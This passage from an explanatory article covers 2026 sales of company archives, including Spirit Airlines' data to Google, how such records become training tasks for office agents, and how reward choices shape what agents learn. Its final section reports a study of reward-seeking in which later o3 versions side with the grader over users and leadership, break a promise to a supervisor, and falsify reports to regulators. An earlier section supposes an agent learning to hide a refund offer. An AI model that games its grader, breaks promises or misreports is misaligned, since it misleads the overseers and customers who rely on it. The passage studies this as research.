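A later revision of the paper is more cautious, partly because it tests whether the reruns give consistent results. Two independent sets of reruns agreed fairly well on the size of the effects, with a correlation of 0.74, but their rankings of the steps had a correlation of only 0.33. By a standard rule of thumb, even a perfect signal would have a correlation of about √0.33 = 0.57 with either ranking. The correlations for the two signals in the table are far lower, although the comparison is loose because the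 revision pooled steps from different runs.

The revision also reports an attempt to rescue runs by returning to a step picked out by a signal and taking a different action. This raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with repeating the recorded action. The signal's advantage over randomly chosen steps was 3.3 points, too uncertain to rule out chance. Most of the benefit apparently came from changing the action rather than from the signal's choice of step.

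A final training test used a smaller model. After three updates, the agent trained with hindsight credit solved two more of 128 tasks than a version trained without knowledge of the outcome, but after six updates it solved two fewer. Only 7 of the 96 groups of attempts used to train it contained both successes and failures, so it could learn little from the results.

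## Company archives: emails and tickets bought to train office agents

A language-model agent's log contains every message it wrote and every tool it used. Office workers leave a less complete record, spread over emails, chats, support tickets and spreadsheets. In 2026, AI developers and their suppliers paid millions of dollars for such records, mostly from companies that had closed.

### The sale of Spirit Airlines' records

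Spirit Airlines, an American budget carrier, stopped flying in May 2026 and auctioned its internal data in August to raise money for its creditors. Google won with a $10 million bid, as Bomey (2026) reported in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*. The next-highest bid, $7.5 million, came from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers.

The archive holds about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so Google is paying less than two cents per message. It also includes calendars, project documents, audits and financial databases. George Washington University's *Google Buys Spirit Airlines Data to Boost AI Capabilities* (2026) also lists about 30 million lines of software code and more than 175,000 employee records. The sale excludes passenger profiles and frequent-flyer records. According to FlowingData, which quotes Gizmodo, it includes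 data on revenue and aircraft operations, which might show how some decisions turned out.

The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. A third party was to remove personal information before the transfer, but the union argued that the data would keep links between its parts that someone could use to piece together information about individuals (ch-aviation). Google had also chosen and paid the firm doing the work (The Next Web, *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*). Members of Congress raised similar worries in an October letter (Office of Rep. Hoyle, 2026). A court-appointed ombudsman recommended approval, but her review covered only risks to customers (EconoTimes, *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data*, 2026). In November, the union withdrew its objection after Google agreed to exclude medical, drug-testing, safety and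 disciplinary records, accept an independent review of the data, and not try to identify or profile employees. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November (Smalley, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, 2026). A day later, EconoTimes noted that nobody had yet confirmed a completed transfer.

### The market for closed companies' data

Most sales are far smaller. heise online's *Lucrative internal data*, which relays a Forbes report, describes a company that received more than $1 million for almost 100 data sets. Typical prices were between $10,000 and $100,000, but those totals suggest most sales were near the bottom of that range. One seller, the captioning company cielo24, had an archive covering 13 years of chats, emails and project tickets, according to the Forbes passage quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

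SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, brokered that sale. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's October article, reports that 47% of SimpleClosure's deals now include code or data. The founder of one cryptocurrency startup received about $25,000 for its code and expected around $15,000 more for files and messages from Slack, Google and other services.

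Buyers also approach companies that are doing well. Eight days after the startup Warmly announced its sale to the software company HubSpot, Mercor offered up to $300,000 for its chats, files and meeting transcripts, according to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Warmly's founder refused. The head of Protege, a data broker, says in the same report that AI developers have largely exhausted the public internet and now need records of people working with each other. Protege had handled at least $100 million of data deals by August, up from about $30 million a year earlier.

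### What the buyers have said

Google says the Spirit data can help improve its products and AI models, and the ombudsman's report confirms that Google intends to train models on the data. Neither statement specifies a method. Google could train a model to predict the emails' text, which would be a form of behaviour cloning, or it could build practice tasks for agents. Smalley cites experts who expect the data to be useful for agents that do professional tasks. It is reasonable to guess that Google plans to train such agents, but Google has not confirmed this.

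The data company Surge AI buys company records to build what it calls "reinforcement-learning gyms", where agents practise tasks. Nick Heiner, who leads this work, told MIT Technology Review that a Slack archive with varied and detailed conversations can be more valuable on its own than another company's chats, emails and calendars combined.

MIT Technology Review also observed that no company has published a test comparing training on such records with the alternatives, so the prices reflect only what buyers hope to gain. A fair test would train two copies of a model on equal numbers of tasks, one copy on tasks from a real archive and the other on tasks from an invented company, then test both on work from a third company.

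### From an archive to a practice task

科创板日报 gives an example of the raw material. A ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email contains the solution, and GitHub stores the resulting code change. Judging by the environments developers build for coding agents, turning these records into a task would take three steps.

The first step is to choose a moment, such as the ticket's arrival, and reconstruct what the engineer knew then. Emails and chats carry dates, so software can remove any sent after that moment. Other files are harder to restore to their earlier state. A policy page may survive only in its final version, and a ticket's status field may already contain the answer. The web pages that forecasting agents search also leak later information.

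The engineer also saw only some of the company's files. An agent that can search every mailbox might find a message the engineer never received, in which a director discusses the fault. But the agent will lack other information the engineer had, because the archive doesn't include phone calls or conversations at someone's desk.

The second step is to give the agent a task and tools, such as a working copy of the mailbox and the ticket system. If the agent asks a colleague something that nobody asked at the time, the archive contains no reply. Another language model can play the colleague, but it has to invent the answer. The further the agent departs from what the engineer did, the more of its environment is made up.

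The last step is to score what the agent did, and the choice of score largely determines what it learns.

### One refund request scored three ways

Suppose an airline moves a flight from 9:00 to 13:30, and a customer who paid $240 asks for the money back. The airline's written policy promises a cash refund when a departure moves by more than three hours. The clerk offers a $240 voucher without mentioning cash, and the customer accepts.

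The archive has 200 requests like this one. Clerks gave vouchers to 170 customers, who then spent an average of $30 a year in new money with the airline. They gave cash to the other 30, who spent an average of $180 a year.

The table scores four possible replies. The business result is the customer's new spending minus any cash the airline paid back, averaged over similar requests. It ignores the cost of the seats that vouchers fill. The rubric, a written list of criteria, gives 2 points for offering cash, 1 for stating the correct amount and 1 for making no promises that a clerk can't approve.

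| Reply | Agreement with the clerk | Result after one year | Result after two years | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voucher, no mention of cash (recorded) | 1 | +$30 | +$60 | 2 of 4 |
| Cash refund | 0 | −$60 | +$120 | 4 of 4 |
| Voucher, with cash mentioned in the last line | 0 | No record | No record | 4 of 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | No record | No record | 1 of 4 |

An agent rewarded for matching the clerks' decisions learns to offer a voucher every time. It agrees with the clerks on 85% of the requests, but it breaks the airline's policy on all of them.

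If the reward is the business result, what the agent learns depends on how long the airline tracks that result. Vouchers are $90 ahead after one year, but cash is $60 ahead after two. An archive from a failed company may end before the second year is over. The two-year figure could also be misleading, because clerks may have paid cash mainly to frequent flyers, who would have kept spending anyway. And this reward gives the agent no reason to tell customers about a refund that the policy promises them, unless telling them improves the business result.

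Training on the rubric teaches an agent the written policy. Unlike the business result, the rubric can also score replies that no clerk ever sent. But the third reply gets full marks even though many customers would miss the offer of cash, so an agent could learn to make the offer easy to miss. If someone writes the criteria by treating the clerk's reply as the ideal answer, "offers a voucher" becomes a criterion, and the rubric rewards agreement with the clerk.

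### What an archive leaves out

The clerk's email contains the reply but usually not the options the clerk considered. The clerk may have considered a cash refund and decided against it, or the refund software may have offered only vouchers. In the second case, the clerk had no decision to make, and the agent would be learning a limitation of the old software.

Archives also lack the reasons that people gave aloud. If a supervisor told a clerk to refund one customer in cash because the customer had threatened to sue, the archive may show a cash refund that looks like any other. The threat is then a confounder that the archive's buyer can't see.

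Nobody recorded propensities either, and the overall rate of cash payments may not reveal them. Clerks paid cash in 30 of the 200 cases, or 15%, but one clerk might have handled those 30 requests and always paid cash, while the others never did. Each clerk's propensity would then be 100% or 0%. Even in that case, if the airline assigned requests to clerks at random, a researcher could compare generous and strict clerks as the bail researchers compared judges. The anonymised data would have to give each clerk a consistent code to show which decisions came from the same person, and the union was worried about links of this kind.

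Results are often in a different database from decisions, if the company measured them at all. To fill in the business columns of the table, a buyer would have to connect each request to the customer's later purchases. The Spirit sale excludes passenger profiles, so Google probably couldn't do this for Spirit's refunds. It might be able to connect fare changes to the revenue of a route. But if analysts cut fares when bookings looked weak, the record would mislead in the same way as the shop's discounts in the forecasting case, and a month's revenue also reflects many other decisions. (The methods for dividing credit among steps in an agent's run face the same difficulty.)

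Excluding disciplinary and safety records protects employees, but it also removes some of the best evidence of which decisions the airline later considered mistakes. Spirit's bankruptcy is a poor substitute for that evidence, because an airline can fail because of fuel prices or debt even when its clerks handle refunds well.

### Agents that follow the grader

An agent trained on any of these scores could learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is more general than learning a rule about vouchers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because an agent that follows the grader behaves like one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

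The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If R₁ is how often a style appears when the grader supposedly prefers it, and R₂ how often it appears when the users do, the measure is

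ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)].

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0% or 100%.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The measure changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two of those other parties. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

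They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could then finish the work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
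| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators.

This evidence about office agents is indirect. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and none of the graders compared the model's work with an employee's past decisions. The increase was also less consistent on one set of longer agent tasks, which are closer to office work. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about the grader, and an agent scored on agreement with past decisions could form many such beliefs. An agent in the refund task might read the policy, recognise that the customer should get cash, and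 still offer a voucher because it expects the grader to compare its reply with the clerk's.

An agent that had merely picked up the clerks' habit would make the same offer. A developer could tell these two agents apart with the method used on o3. The developer would train one copy of the agent on documents in which the grader checks replies against past decisions and the airline's managers want the written policy followed. A second copy would get documents with the two preferences swapped. If both copies keep offering vouchers, the agent has learned the habit, and more examples of clerks getting it wrong might correct it. If only the first copy does, the agent is following the grader. A better rubric would then improve its scores, but its behaviour could change again once it believed nobody was grading it.
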